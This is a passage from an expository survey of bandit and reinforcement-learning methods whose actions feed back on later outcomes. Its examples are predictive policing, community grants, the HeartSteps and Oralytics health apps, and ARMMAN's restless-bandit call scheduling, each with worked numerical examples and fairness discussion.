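*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) tested the feedback loop on crime records from Baltimore. The simulation replayed 300 days of crimes recorded in 2019, and each predictive policing program set where 40 or 400 officers went each day. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, and the programs trained on the crimes these officers detected. In half of the eight settings, the programs also received resident reports of a random 40% of crimes.

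The study compared PredPol with hot-spot maps, an older method that marks areas where recorded crime is dense. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, averaged over the 300 days, in seven of the eight settings, and it had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighbourhoods in five. The researchers conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster than hot-spot maps, so it might do worse over a longer period. The evidence for this is mixed, since a hot-spot map based on the latest month of data had the fastest-growing gap in police share in five settings.

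When the programs trained on all types of crime, White neighbourhoods tended to get more officers, unlike in the Oakland simulations. Which neighbourhoods get too many patrols therefore depends on the city and its records. The study treats recorded crime as the true amount of crime, so it can't detect bias already in those records.

Semsar and colleagues review several earlier tests. A randomized trial in Los Angeles compared days when human analysts chose the patrol areas with days when an algorithm did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. The trial did not measure how patrols concentrate after long use. In a simulation of Bogotá, districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates warranted. In another study, researchers spread artificial crimes at random, and hot spots still formed within 48 simulated days. The hot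 spots disappeared when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues point out that the police in that simulation could cover only ten areas, so the shortage of officers may have caused the pattern as much as the model did.

Neither the Baltimore replay nor the urn model allows patrols to prevent crime. In the replay, each crime happens on its recorded day no matter how many officers are nearby.

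### When patrols change the crime rate

Tang, Ho and Liu (2020), in *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, let a district's crime rate depend on how heavily police have patrolled it. In each round, the department gives district k a share p_k of its patrols. The effect of past patrols is a weighted average of all the shares so far:

f_k(t) = Σ γ^(t−s) p_k(s) / Σ γ^(t−s)

Both sums run over rounds s from 1 to t. γ measures how slowly the effect of a patrol fades, not how much the department values later rewards. If γ is 0.5 and a district got 100%, 0% and 50% of patrols in three successive weeks, then f is (0.25 + 0 + 0.5)/1.75, or about 0.43. In the policing example, the crime rate falls linearly from its highest level at f = 0 to its lowest at f = 1. The reward is the number of crimes caught, calculated by multiplying each district's share of patrols by its crime rate and adding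 the results.

Suppose that going from no patrols to constant patrol lowers the crime rate from 0.8 to 0.2 in North and from 0.4 to 0.2 in South. If the department keeps the same split of patrols until crime rates settle, the results are as follows.

| Patrols in North | Crime rate in North | Crime rate in South | Crimes caught per round | Both crime rates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
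| 75% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An even split catches the most crime. A standard bandit algorithm treats each district's average catch as fixed, so it moves patrols to whichever district currently has the higher average. North's average is higher until it gets 75% of the patrols. Both districts then average 0.35, and the algorithm stops moving patrols. The department catches 0.05 fewer crimes per round than it would with an even split, or 50,000 fewer over a million rounds. Tang and colleagues prove that, in a similar two-arm case, regret grows in proportion to time for two standard methods, Thompson sampling and algorithms based on upper confidence bounds.

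Tang and colleagues' algorithm learns the value of each division of patrols rather than of each district. Each district's share comes from a grid, such as multiples of 10%, and what the algorithm learns about North at 30% applies to every division that gives North 30%. Like Arora and colleagues' block method, it holds each choice for many rounds, called a phase. But it learns only from the later rounds of a phase, when the effects of previous patrols have mostly faded and the crime rate is close to its settled level. At γ = 0.9, about 22 rounds remove 90% of the initial gap, and 44 rounds remove 99%.

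With K districts and T rounds, regret is on the order of K × T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than that order. The average regret per round therefore falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold. The rate is slow because the algorithm must search a continuous range of shares. The same lower bound applies even when crime responds only to the current division of patrols, and waiting for the effects of past patrols to fade adds only a constant factor.

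That factor can be large in practice. If a round is a week, and the department ignores the first 22 weeks of results for each division of patrols between two districts and then measures for another 22, trying eleven divisions takes more than nine years.

Regret here compares the learner with the best fixed division. Tang and colleagues chose this comparison because finding the best policy that changes over time would mean solving an MDP with a continuous state space. In the North and South example, the fixed comparison is enough, because the effects are linear and no changing schedule beats the even split in the long run. If crime responds more abruptly, concentrating patrols in one district at a time might catch more, and the regret bound wouldn't count the crime missed by keeping the division fixed.

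The choice of reward matters more than the choice of benchmark, because an algorithm that accounts for its effect on the world will use that knowledge to increase whatever reward its designers chose. In the table, the division of patrols that catches the most crime also leaves residents with the most crime. The standard bandit leaves them with less, even though its regret never stops growing, and patrolling only North leaves them with the least. Tang and colleagues take their reward, the number of crimes caught, from earlier work and acknowledge that police have other goals, including prevention.

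### Funding a community that starts behind

*Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (Lindner, Heidari and Krause, 2021) studies a decision-maker who gives one grant at a time to one of several communities. Each community's return depends on how many grants it has already received. The return rises at first, by smaller amounts each time, and may fall after some point. It does not change when the grant goes to another community.

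Suppose a city makes 20 annual grants. East returns 0.50 from its first grant, 0.55 from its second and 0.60 from its third. Each further grant returns 0.05 less than the one before, until the return settles at 0.40. West returns 0.20 from its first grant, and each further grant returns 0.05 more until the return reaches 0.80.

A greedy city tries each community once and then always funds the one with the higher latest return. East's return never falls below 0.40 and West's stays at 0.20, so East gets every remaining grant. An ordinary bandit algorithm explores a little more, but if it gives West one grant in twenty, West needs about 120 years to receive the six grants that would raise its return above East's. As with the myopic lender in the opening section, ordinary regret doesn't reveal the problem.

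Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Single-Peaked Optimism (SPO), ranks communities by the most they could still return. If a community's return is rising, SPO assumes that it will keep rising by the same amount as its latest increase, up to a maximum of 1. The actual return can't exceed this forecast, because increases never get larger. If the return is falling, SPO assumes that it will stay at its latest value, which is again the best case.

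With 20 grants to make, SPO starts by giving each community three. East's return is then 0.60 and rising, so its forecast for the remaining 14 years is 12.6, compared with 9.45 for West. SPO funds East again, and its return drops to 0.55. East's forecast is now 13 × 0.55 = 7.15 and West's is 8.45, so SPO switches to West and stays there.

| Rule | Grants to East | Grants to West | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
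| Greedy | 19 | 1 | 8.55 |
| Always East | 20 | 0 | 8.75 |
| SPO | 4 | 16 | 11.10 |
| Always West | 0 | 20 | 12.10 |

The best policy is to fund West from the start, so SPO's policy regret is 1.00 and the greedy city's is 3.55. The best policy depends on the horizon, however. With only ten grants, always funding East would return 4.75, compared with 4.25 for always funding West.

Lindner and colleagues prove that if the returns have no random variation, SPO's average policy regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. They first show that every community's return settles at some limit. Over a long enough period, always funding the community with the highest limit is nearly optimal. They then show that the share of grants SPO gives the other communities tends to zero, because those communities' returns eventually fall short of its forecasts. The theorem does not specify how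 long this takes.

SPO depends on the assumption that increases shrink over time. Suppose West returned 0.20 from each of its first five grants and only then began to improve, perhaps because a new clinic needs several years of funding before it can open. Because the first three grants showed no growth, SPO would forecast 0.20 for every future year and never fund West again. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model also excludes returns that recover after falling.

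When returns are noisy, SPO estimates whether a community is improving. It considers every curve that rises by shrinking amounts and fits the observations within their margins of error, then bases its forecast on the one with the highest future total. If no such curve fits, it treats the community as past its peak. The researchers prove that the forecast is an upper bound while returns are rising, provided the margins of error hold, but their regret guarantee covers only the noise-free version.

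They tested this version on the credit data that Liu and colleagues used, with four ethnic groups as the arms. In each round, a bank could approve one applicant, the one with the highest remaining score in the chosen group. The reward was the change in the group's average score, using the score changes Liu and colleagues assumed. SPO had lower policy regret than six other algorithms over long horizons, but greedy methods and variants of standard bandits sometimes did better over short ones. The pattern was the same in a simulated recommender whose items lose their novelty. In the credit simulation, rewards eventually fall because the bank works its way down to riskier applicants, so the curves reflect the order of the list more than any development of the group.

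### Falling rewards are easy, rising rewards are hard

If rewards only fall with use, the greedy rule is optimal because an arm's later rewards are never higher than its next one. Suppose one arm gives rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in turn and another gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. In four rounds, greedy takes 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the four highest rewards available. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) covers noisy rewards that fall with use or with time, and gives regret on the order of √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for rewards that never change. The hard case is a mixture of arms that wear out with use and arms that change by themselves.

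Rising rewards are much harder. In *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift*, Amichay and Mansour (2025) consider arms whose average reward grows by a constant amount with each use. If two identical arms each give a reward of 0.001 on the first use, 0.002 on the second and so on, a learner that uses one arm for all 1,000 rounds earns about 500, while one that divides its choices evenly earns about 250. In a standard bandit, dividing choices between identical arms doesn't reduce the expected total reward.

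Amichay and Mansour's algorithm tries each arm many times and estimates how fast it improves by comparing its average reward in the first and second halves of those trials. It then commits to the arm with the highest predicted total. A small error in the estimated growth rate adds up over the remaining rounds, so the algorithm needs many trials. Its regret is on the order of K^(3/5) × T^(4/5), which no algorithm can improve except by logarithmic factors. For two arms and a million rounds, that is about 96,000, ignoring constants, compared with about 1,400 for a standard bandit. They also show that an earlier algorithm for rising rewards has regret proportional to T in their hardest cases.

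*Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) measures a problem's difficulty by how many times the learner must choose the best arm before it can recognize that arm as the best. A slow starter like West makes this number large.

When growth slows at an unknown point, even regret that grows more slowly than T may be out of reach. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, therefore measure an algorithm by the ratio of the best possible reward to the reward the algorithm earns. With k arms, the worst-case ratio is on the order of k for a deterministic algorithm and √k for a randomized one.

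Suppose a city has 100 annual grants to divide among 25 communities. All of them improve identically for their first 20 grants, after which only one continues to improve. Testing a community takes 20 grants, so the city can test at most five and has a one in five chance of finding the right one. This is consistent with Lindner and colleagues' theorem, which applies when the improvement curves stay fixed as the horizon grows, so that testing a community eventually takes a negligible share of the time. In this example, by contrast, the test can get longer as the horizon does.

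If every community reaches at least half of its final return in the first quarter of the period, and more generally at least a fraction √x of it in the first fraction x, the achievable ratio improves from the order of k^(1/2) to about k^(1/3), or from 5 to 3 with 25 communities. A city could use records from similar past programmes to choose an algorithm suited to such curves. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) lists as an open question exactly when regret can grow more slowly than T for rewards of this kind.

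### What each restriction buys

These models all have to limit how rewards may respond to past actions because, as the opening section explained, Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every possible response. Their proof uses an extreme response, but milder ones can also make a particular algorithm fail.

Their other example targets EXP3, a well-known bandit algorithm for changing environments. The environment runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss to the probability the copy gives it. It is as if burglars knew the patrol algorithm and avoided each district in proportion to the chance of meeting an officer there. EXP3 ends up choosing every action equally often, and its total loss grows in proportion to time. A player who always chose the same action would lose far less, because the copy would keep lowering that action's probability.

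A greedy choice can still be optimal when results depend on past allocations, as long as that dependence doesn't change how today's options compare. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Long Horizon Rewards* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2023) models actions whose rewards arrive over many later rounds and add together. Suppose every grant delivers 60% of its benefit this year and 40% next year. The grant with the largest immediate benefit then also has the largest total, so a city that knows the benefits does best by choosing greedily. Learning the benefits is harder, because each year's result mixes the effects of several grants.

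| Model | How rewards may respond to past actions | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Not at all, and only the records change | Correcting the records is enough |
| Qin and colleagues | Effects of separate actions add up | The myopic policy is optimal |
| Arora and colleagues | Only the last m actions matter | Policy regret of order T^(2/3) |
| Tang and colleagues | Effects settle quickly once the allocation stays the same | Regret of order K × T^(2/3) against the best fixed allocation |
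| Lindner and colleagues | Each arm depends on its own use, rising ever more slowly and perhaps then falling | Average policy regret tends to zero without noise |
| Amichay and Mansour | Each arm improves by a constant amount per use | Policy regret of order K^(3/5) × T^(4/5) |

The condition in Tang and colleagues' model covers more cases than their formula. The learner needs to know only that the effect of a steady allocation approaches a fixed level at some minimum speed, not how past patrols affect crime. The condition excludes cases where the damage is permanent. If heavy policing drives shops out of a district for good, a later phase with fewer patrols won't show what the district would have been like without the heavy policing.

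### Higher total reward and the gap between groups

Lindner and colleagues measure long-term disparity by policy regret, which they justify with the fitness argument that resources should go to those who will make the best use of them. They also say that need and rights should take precedence in many domains, and suggest that potential for growth might count only after every community has received a reasonable minimum.

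Low policy regret helps West in the example, but only because West has the higher ceiling. If West's return stopped rising at 0.35, the best policy would give East every grant, and a learner with low policy regret would leave West, the poorer community, almost without funding. Even with the original numbers, SPO leaves a gap in returns, turning a lead of 0.30 for East into a lead of 0.25 for West.

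Rising rewards can also create a gap where none existed. In Amichay and Mansour's example with identical arms, the best policy pulls only one of them. If the arms are two equally poor towns and there are 1,000 grants to give, that policy gives all of them to one town.

It isn't clear whether more or fewer patrols would favour a group. Semsar and colleagues, drawing on the book *The New Jim Crow*, describe police presence as often reassuring in White communities and a cause of fear in Black ones. A model rewarded only for crimes caught doesn't account for this difference. Cutting North's share of patrols from 75% to 50% could relieve its residents or leave them less safe, and the department couldn't tell which from the rise in crimes caught.

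Both models can include a fairness requirement. Tang and colleagues show how to limit the gap between groups in some measure, such as socioeconomic status, by adding a penalty to the reward, but the learner must then observe that measure in every round. A minimum share is easier to apply. If the city guarantees each community five of the 20 grants, East keeps a quarter of the funding, and the best total return falls about 11%, from 12.10 to 10.80.

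## Health messages on a phone, where each prompt tires the user

A phone message that suggests a short walk may get someone moving today but also make them more likely to ignore the next message. One way to handle this is to keep the bandit but subtract from each message's reward the harm it will probably do later.

HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm behind its second version, built for a 90-day trial of people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a walking suggestion. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes, so a gain of 0.10 means about 10% more steps.

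The design relies on data from the first version, which 37 inactive adults used for 42 days. At each of the five daily times, the app sent a suggestion with 30% probability. Researchers call this a micro-randomized trial because it randomizes every decision, not just who gets the app. The suggestions had less effect the longer a person had been in the study, and they also seemed to have less effect when the person had recently received many.

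### How HeartSteps decides

The algorithm first estimates how much a suggestion would raise the reward right now. It models this effect as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the person's location and how much they use the app. The weights start at values based on the first trial, and the algorithm updates them every night from the person's own data. Each estimate of the effect comes with a standard deviation that measures its uncertainty.

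It then uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. If the effect has a 70% chance of being positive, the algorithm sends the suggestion with 70% probability. HeartSteps keeps this probability between 10% and 80% so that the algorithm always explores and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

Up to this point the algorithm is an ordinary bandit. To account for tiredness, it keeps a running score of recent prompts, called the dosage:

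next dosage = 0.95 × current dosage + 1 if the app has sent a prompt since the last decision

A dosage of 4 rises to 4.8 by the next decision if the person gets a prompt and falls to 3.8 if they don't. If prompts stop, the dosage halves in a little under three days.

The charge for sending a suggestion at dosage x is

η(x) = γ × (H(x, don't send) − H(x, send))

where H is the total discounted reward the algorithm expects from the next decision onwards. The algorithm now sends the suggestion with the probability that its effect is greater than η(x), not just greater than zero. Under the standard assumption, the two values of H are equal and the charge is zero, which is why the myopic policy is optimal there.

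To calculate H, the algorithm solves a small MDP every night. In this MDP, actions can change only the dosage. The rest of the state, such as location and temperature, varies at random with the frequencies seen so far. The algorithm then averages the result with an estimate from the first trial.

### One decision, with and without the charge

Suppose the algorithm estimates that a suggestion now would raise the reward by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose also that each extra point of dosage lowers the reward by 0.02 at every later decision. The suggestion adds 1 point of dosage at the next decision, 0.95 at the one after that, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the charge is

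0.02 × (0.9 + 0.9² × 0.95 + 0.9³ × 0.95² + …) = 0.02 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.124

| | No charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from sending | +0.10 | −0.024 |
| Chance that sending is better | 98% | 31% |
| Probability of sending | 80% (the maximum) | 31% |

The example is simpler than the app, where the charge changes with the current dosage.

### Why not learn a full MDP?

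The algorithm makes 450 decisions for each person in the 90-day trial. Even if four yes-or-no features described the whole situation, an MDP learner would have 16 states and two actions, and would have to estimate 480 transition probabilities from those 450 decisions. The data are also noisy, because a wristband counts some hand movements as steps. Looking further ahead makes the estimates even less reliable, and people may lose interest in the app before the algorithm has learned anything useful.

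Using the dosage avoids most of this because it follows a formula that the designers chose, so the algorithm only has to learn how dosage relates to steps. This approach assumes that the prompts affect nothing else about the person.

### Simulations and a pilot

Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated versions of the 37 people from the first trial. They set it up with data from two-thirds of them, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until everyone had been in the test group. The algorithm received more total reward than an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of the 37. The average gain was about 30 over 450 decisions, or roughly 7% more steps per half-hour.

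The two algorithms differed in more than the penalty for tiring the user, since HeartSteps also protects against errors in predicting how much people walk without a suggestion. Better evidence for the penalty itself comes from how the researchers chose the discount factor. They tried six values, including zero, which removes the penalty, and 0.9 did best in all three rounds. But the simulation shared the algorithm's assumption that dosage affects steps linearly, which may not hold for real people.

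The pilot of the second version had eight participants. Seven of them walked more after the suggestions began than in their first week, and the average increase was 125 steps per half-hour. The pilot had no control group, and the rest of the app started at the same time, so the suggestions may not have caused the increase.

The pilot was more useful for showing where the algorithm went wrong. One participant responded well at first but began to lose interest around 10 July. The probability of a suggestion didn't start to fall until 16 July because the penalty for tiring the user reacted too slowly. For another participant, the estimated effect fell below zero, yet the algorithm kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. Liao and colleagues began revising the algorithm in response.

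*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports on a much larger trial of a different exercise app, with 7,711 people. In the first month, people whose app used a learning algorithm added 676 steps a day to their earlier average, compared with 390 in the control group. In the second month the figures were 490 and 289, so the algorithm's advantage shrank from 286 steps a day to 201. This decline shows why a month of good results is weak evidence about a year, although the trial didn't test the HeartSteps charge.

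### A toothbrushing app with a hand-set cost

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, connects to an electric toothbrush and decides twice a day whether to send an encouraging message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain how they built tiredness into its reward. The reward is the number of seconds of good brushing, up to 180, minus a cost that applies only when the app sends a message:

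- 100 if the person has recently brushed well (more than 111 seconds on average) and got messages more than half the time
- another 100 if they have recently got messages more than 80% of the time, however well they brush

"Recently" means a weighted average over the past week. Suppose someone has been brushing well and getting 60% of possible messages. They brush for 130 seconds after a message and would have brushed for 120 without one. The message added 10 seconds, but the algorithm records a reward of 30, when it would have recorded 120 without the message. It therefore learns to send fewer messages to people in that situation.

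Unlike the HeartSteps penalty, this one depends on how well the person is doing as well as on past messages. It is also fixed, whereas HeartSteps recalculates its penalty every night.

Dental and behavioural experts on the team chose the thresholds. The researchers chose the size of the penalties using a simulator built from the brushing records of 13 people. None of the 13 had received messages, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond. In the simulator, people who got too many messages lost 20%, 50% or all of their responsiveness, and recovered it if they got fewer messages for a week.

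Using no penalty gave the worst results in every version. The faster users tired, the higher the best penalty was. The first penalty was useless for the quarter of users who brushed worst, because they rarely brushed well enough for it to apply. The researchers planned to set both penalties at 100, a middle value.

The test favoured the cost, however, because the simulated users tired at exactly the thresholds that trigger it. The simulations show that a cost helps if the experts are right about when people tire, but not whether the experts are right.

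### What the Oralytics trial found

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. With only 140 decisions per person, the algorithm used one model for everyone and updated it weekly. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 72 participants whose data were usable. It tests whether the algorithm learned anything real and leaves the planned analyses of dental health for later.

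An algorithm that randomizes its choices can seem to find patterns by chance. To check for this, they used a method from *Did we personalize?* (2023), a paper by members of the HeartSteps team. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the whole trial 500 times as if messages made no difference in that situation, then compared the results with what the algorithm had learned in the real trial.

The algorithm correctly found that messages helped in the evening for people who had been brushing badly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also correctly found that they didn't help in the morning for people who were brushing almost well enough, had received more messages and had opened the app. In a third situation, the algorithm seemed to have learned that messages worked, but the simulated trials produced the same pattern by chance.

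The algorithm's penalty for sending messages may seldom have applied. In three-quarters of decisions, the person had recently received messages no more than about 45% of the time, which is below both thresholds (50% and 80%) in the 2022 design. Perhaps the penalty kept messages rare, or the algorithm would have sent few anyway. To find out, the trial would have needed a second group whose algorithm had no penalty.

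The cost wasn't designed to account for messages that arrived after the person had already brushed. The app based its message times on when participants said they usually brushed, and it never updated those times. In a later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days when a participant both received a message and brushed, the person had brushed before the message arrived. Those messages couldn't improve that session, but they still counted towards the person's recent total, so they could make the app hold back later messages that might have worked.

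In the same team's second trial, which is still running, the app instead sends each message with a fixed probability of 50%, and the algorithm learns only when to send it. This caps the average at one message a day without any estimate of how quickly people tire. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of brushing sessions began within three hours after the scheduled message time, compared with 48.8% within three hours after the times they had given at the start. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a registry listing, gives a planned enrolment of 230 and a completion date of September 2027. Only one arm gets the coaching, so this trial can show whether the messages improve brushing.

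### Loops the charge leaves out

Adding a penalty for prompting is a simple way to make a bandit account for a feedback loop that its designers already know about. HeartSteps adds one variable to a bandit, and Oralytics adds three thresholds and two penalties. Neither has to learn how a person changes from day to day.

But both apps leave out habits. A walk today may make a walk tomorrow more likely, which would be a reason to send more suggestions. HeartSteps records yesterday's step count, but the model used to calculate its penalty treats that count as random, so it ignores any effect a suggestion has on the next day's activity. The penalty in Oralytics can never be negative, so it can only discourage messages. If the main long-term effect of a message is to build a habit, both apps will send too few messages.

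A charge can also be wrong for a particular person. Suppose the person in the worked example never tires. Without the charge, they would get the suggestion 80% of the time and gain an average of 0.08 per decision. With it, they get the suggestion 31% of the time and gain 0.03, so they lose more than half of the benefit. An algorithm that learns from the person's data can correct this, but slowly, because it sends fewer suggestions to learn from. A charge may also go out of date between trials. Gazi and colleagues note that the target population, the technology and the messages have all changed over four HeartSteps deployments.

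Newer designs represent tiredness as a state instead of a penalty. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) models HeartSteps, where too many notifications lower a person's engagement, which makes later notifications less effective. The reward is the person's commitment to being active, which the app can measure only by sending a survey, and surveys also lower engagement. An algorithm that sometimes sent surveys did worse at first than one that never did, then gained reward faster as it learned how people responded. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) keeps the bandit but lets each action's reward fall with use and recover with rest.

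None of these changes settles whether the app has the right goal. Steps in the next half-hour and seconds of brushing are easy to measure, but *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, notes that raising short-term measures like these may not improve lasting health. It adds that when someone stops responding, the missing data may mean they have given up on the app.

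### Whether some groups benefit less

There is little evidence on how these apps affect different groups. Liao and colleagues report results person by person, and 37 people are too few to compare groups. The designers of Oralytics judged each possible penalty for prompting partly by how it affected the worst brushers, which protects people who are doing badly but doesn't show which groups they belong to.

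Gullapalli and colleagues checked whether age, gender, race or ethnicity predicted who gained most from better-timed messages, and found no clear pattern. But with so few participants, they could have missed small or moderate differences, and they measured only whether messages arrived at a useful time, not whether anyone brushed better. The second trial should add to this, since its researchers plan to include demographics in their analysis, according to a listing from Veeva, a software company that republishes trial registrations.

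Applying the same charge to everyone could create a disparity if groups tire at different rates. Suppose people in group A tire as the worked example assumes, people in group B don't tire at all, and the app uses a charge of 0.124 for both. The charge raises group A's long-run reward by about 0.01 per decision, because it prevents suggestions that do slightly more harm than good. It lowers group B's by about 0.05 per decision. If the designers estimated the charge from a trial made up mostly of people like those in group A, the charge would look like an improvement in their data.

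## Calls to new mothers in India, where each person has a changing state

HeartSteps can prompt all its users at once, so its algorithm decides about each person separately. A health worker can make only so many phone calls in a day, so calling one person means not calling someone else. ARMMAN, a non-profit organisation in India, has to choose whom to call each week. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded health messages of one to two minutes, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months.

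Health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening and to fix practical problems, such as messages that arrive at a bad time. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20,000 women were enrolling each month and that staff could make 1,000 calls a week. Even if nobody got a second call, they could phone only about one in five new enrollees.

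### Each mother as an arm

From 2020 to 2025, ARMMAN worked with researchers, mostly from Google and Harvard, on a program that picks whom to call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole project. The researchers treated the problem as a restless bandit in which each woman is an arm. A woman is engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged otherwise. The reward is the number of engaged women, and the staff can call at most K women a week.

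Each woman has her own small MDP with two states (engaged or not) and two actions (call or don't call). Four probabilities give her chance of being engaged next week for each combination of state and action. The bandit is called "restless" because she may stop listening or start again even when nobody calls her. Because a call changes her chances, the model includes the population feedback that a standard bandit leaves out.

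If calls were unlimited, a planner could solve each woman's MDP separately. Because they are limited, the best use of a call depends on the states of all the women. For the 7,668 women in one group of the first trial, the number of possible combinations of states has more than 2,300 digits. In the 1990s, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard, even when the planner knows every probability. This means finding an exact solution is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, so computer scientists don't expect a fast exact method to exist.

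### The Whittle index

The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. The planner receives an imaginary subsidy for every week in which a woman gets no call. Her Whittle index is the smallest subsidy that makes not calling her as good as calling her. The planner calculates each woman's index separately and each week calls the K women with the highest indices.

Suppose that Asha and Bina have both stopped listening, and that a call makes no difference to a woman who is already engaged. Let p be a woman's chance of starting again without a call, c her chance after a call, and s the chance that she stays engaged once she is. At the index, the planner loses nothing by never calling her, so D, the value of having her engaged instead of not engaged, satisfies

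D = 1 + γ(s − p)D

An engaged woman is worth 1 more this week and is more likely to be engaged next week, by s − p. The subsidy cancels because the planner receives it in both states. A call raises her chance of being engaged next week by c − p, so

index = γ(c − p)D = γ(c − p)/(1 − γ(s − p))

With a discount factor of 0.9, the two women compare as follows.

| | Asha | Bina |
|---|---|---|
| Starts again without a call (p) | 10% | 50% |
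| Starts again after a call (c) | 40% | 90% |
| Stays engaged (s) | 90% | 60% |
| Gain next week from a call | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Value of being engaged (D) | 3.57 | 1.10 |
| Whittle index | 0.96 | 0.40 |

A myopic planner would call Bina, while the Whittle rule picks Asha, who won't come back on her own but will probably stay if she returns. The rule isn't always optimal, but Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss showed in 1990 that, under certain conditions, its average reward approaches the best possible as the number of arms grows.

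### Gittins and the other tradition of bandits

As early as 1979, the statistician John Gittins published a solution for bandits whose arms change state only when the player chooses them. His index for an arm is the highest average reward per round, with later rounds discounted, that the player can get by playing it for a while and then stopping. At a discount factor of 0.9, an arm that pays 0 the first time, 1 the second time and nothing afterwards has an index of 0.9/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.47. It therefore ranks above an arm that always pays 0.4, although its first reward is lower.

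Choosing the arm with the highest Gittins index is optimal if the arms are independent and only the chosen arm changes state. In Whittle's restless bandits, the other arms can change state too, so this rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The communities in Lindner and colleagues' model are independent arms that change state only when chosen, but the city doesn't know their returns in advance.

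The standard assumption that actions don't affect later contexts or payoffs therefore belongs to one tradition of bandit research, which studies how to learn unknown but fixed averages. In the tradition of Gittins and Whittle, the player usually knows how arms respond and has to plan. ARMMAN needed both learning and planning, because nobody knew the four probabilities for a newly enrolled woman.

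### The first field trial

In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) estimated these probabilities from the records of 4,238 women who had enrolled in 2020. Few had received a call, so there was too little data to estimate a call's effect on any one woman. The researchers sorted the women into 40 clusters by how they moved between states without a call, then pooled the records in each cluster. They assigned each new woman to a cluster using her registration details, such as age, education and income.

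The trial ran for seven weeks from April 2021, and the researchers randomly assigned 23,003 women to three groups. One group got no extra calls. In the second, staff called women in order of enrolment, and in the third they used the Whittle index to choose whom to call. The second and third groups each received the same number of calls, about 225 a week. Each week the researchers counted how many fewer women were engaged than at the start, and they added up these drops over the seven weeks.

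| Group | Women | Total engagement drops |
|---|---|---|
| No extra calls | 7,667 | 1,944 |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 7,668 | 1,843 |
| Calls by Whittle index | 7,668 | 1,322 |

The index group had 32% fewer drops than the group without calls (p = 0.044) and 28% fewer than the group called in order of enrolment (p = 0.098). Calling in order of enrolment made no clear difference compared with no calls. The absolute effect was modest. In an average week, engagement was 3.6 percentage points below its starting level without calls and 2.5 points below it with the index. The index prevented about four drops for every ten calls.

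In the first week, it sent every call to women who had stopped listening, all from four clusters. The women called in the other group came from 20 clusters, and 36% were still engaged. Mate and colleagues also simulated a mix of women like Bina and women who rarely return without a call. In that simulation, calling whoever would gain most by the next week sometimes did worse than calling at random. In the real trial, 48% of the women had less than a 20% chance of returning without a call.

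### Better predictions, worse results

But in two follow-up trials, the index did not prevent a significant number of drops. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes the trials, which involved 44,000 women in January 2022 and 15,000 in May 2022. Each used the previous trial's records to estimate the probabilities. The May model predicted the women's changes of state more accurately than the 2021 model had, but its calls were less effective.

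A more accurate model doesn't always lead to better decisions, because most prediction errors don't change who gets called. A large error in a woman's probabilities has no effect if her index is far below the cut-off, but a small error can send a call to the wrong person if her index is near it. The team therefore used decision-focused learning, which adjusts the prediction model to increase the engagement its calls would have produced on past records, instead of making each probability as accurate as possible.

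The test included 9,000 women in three equal groups. Two groups got 300 calls a week each, and the third got none. After six weeks, the third group had 1,765 drops. The group called using the decision-focused method had 560 fewer, or about 32%, and the group called using the older method had 181 fewer, or 10%.

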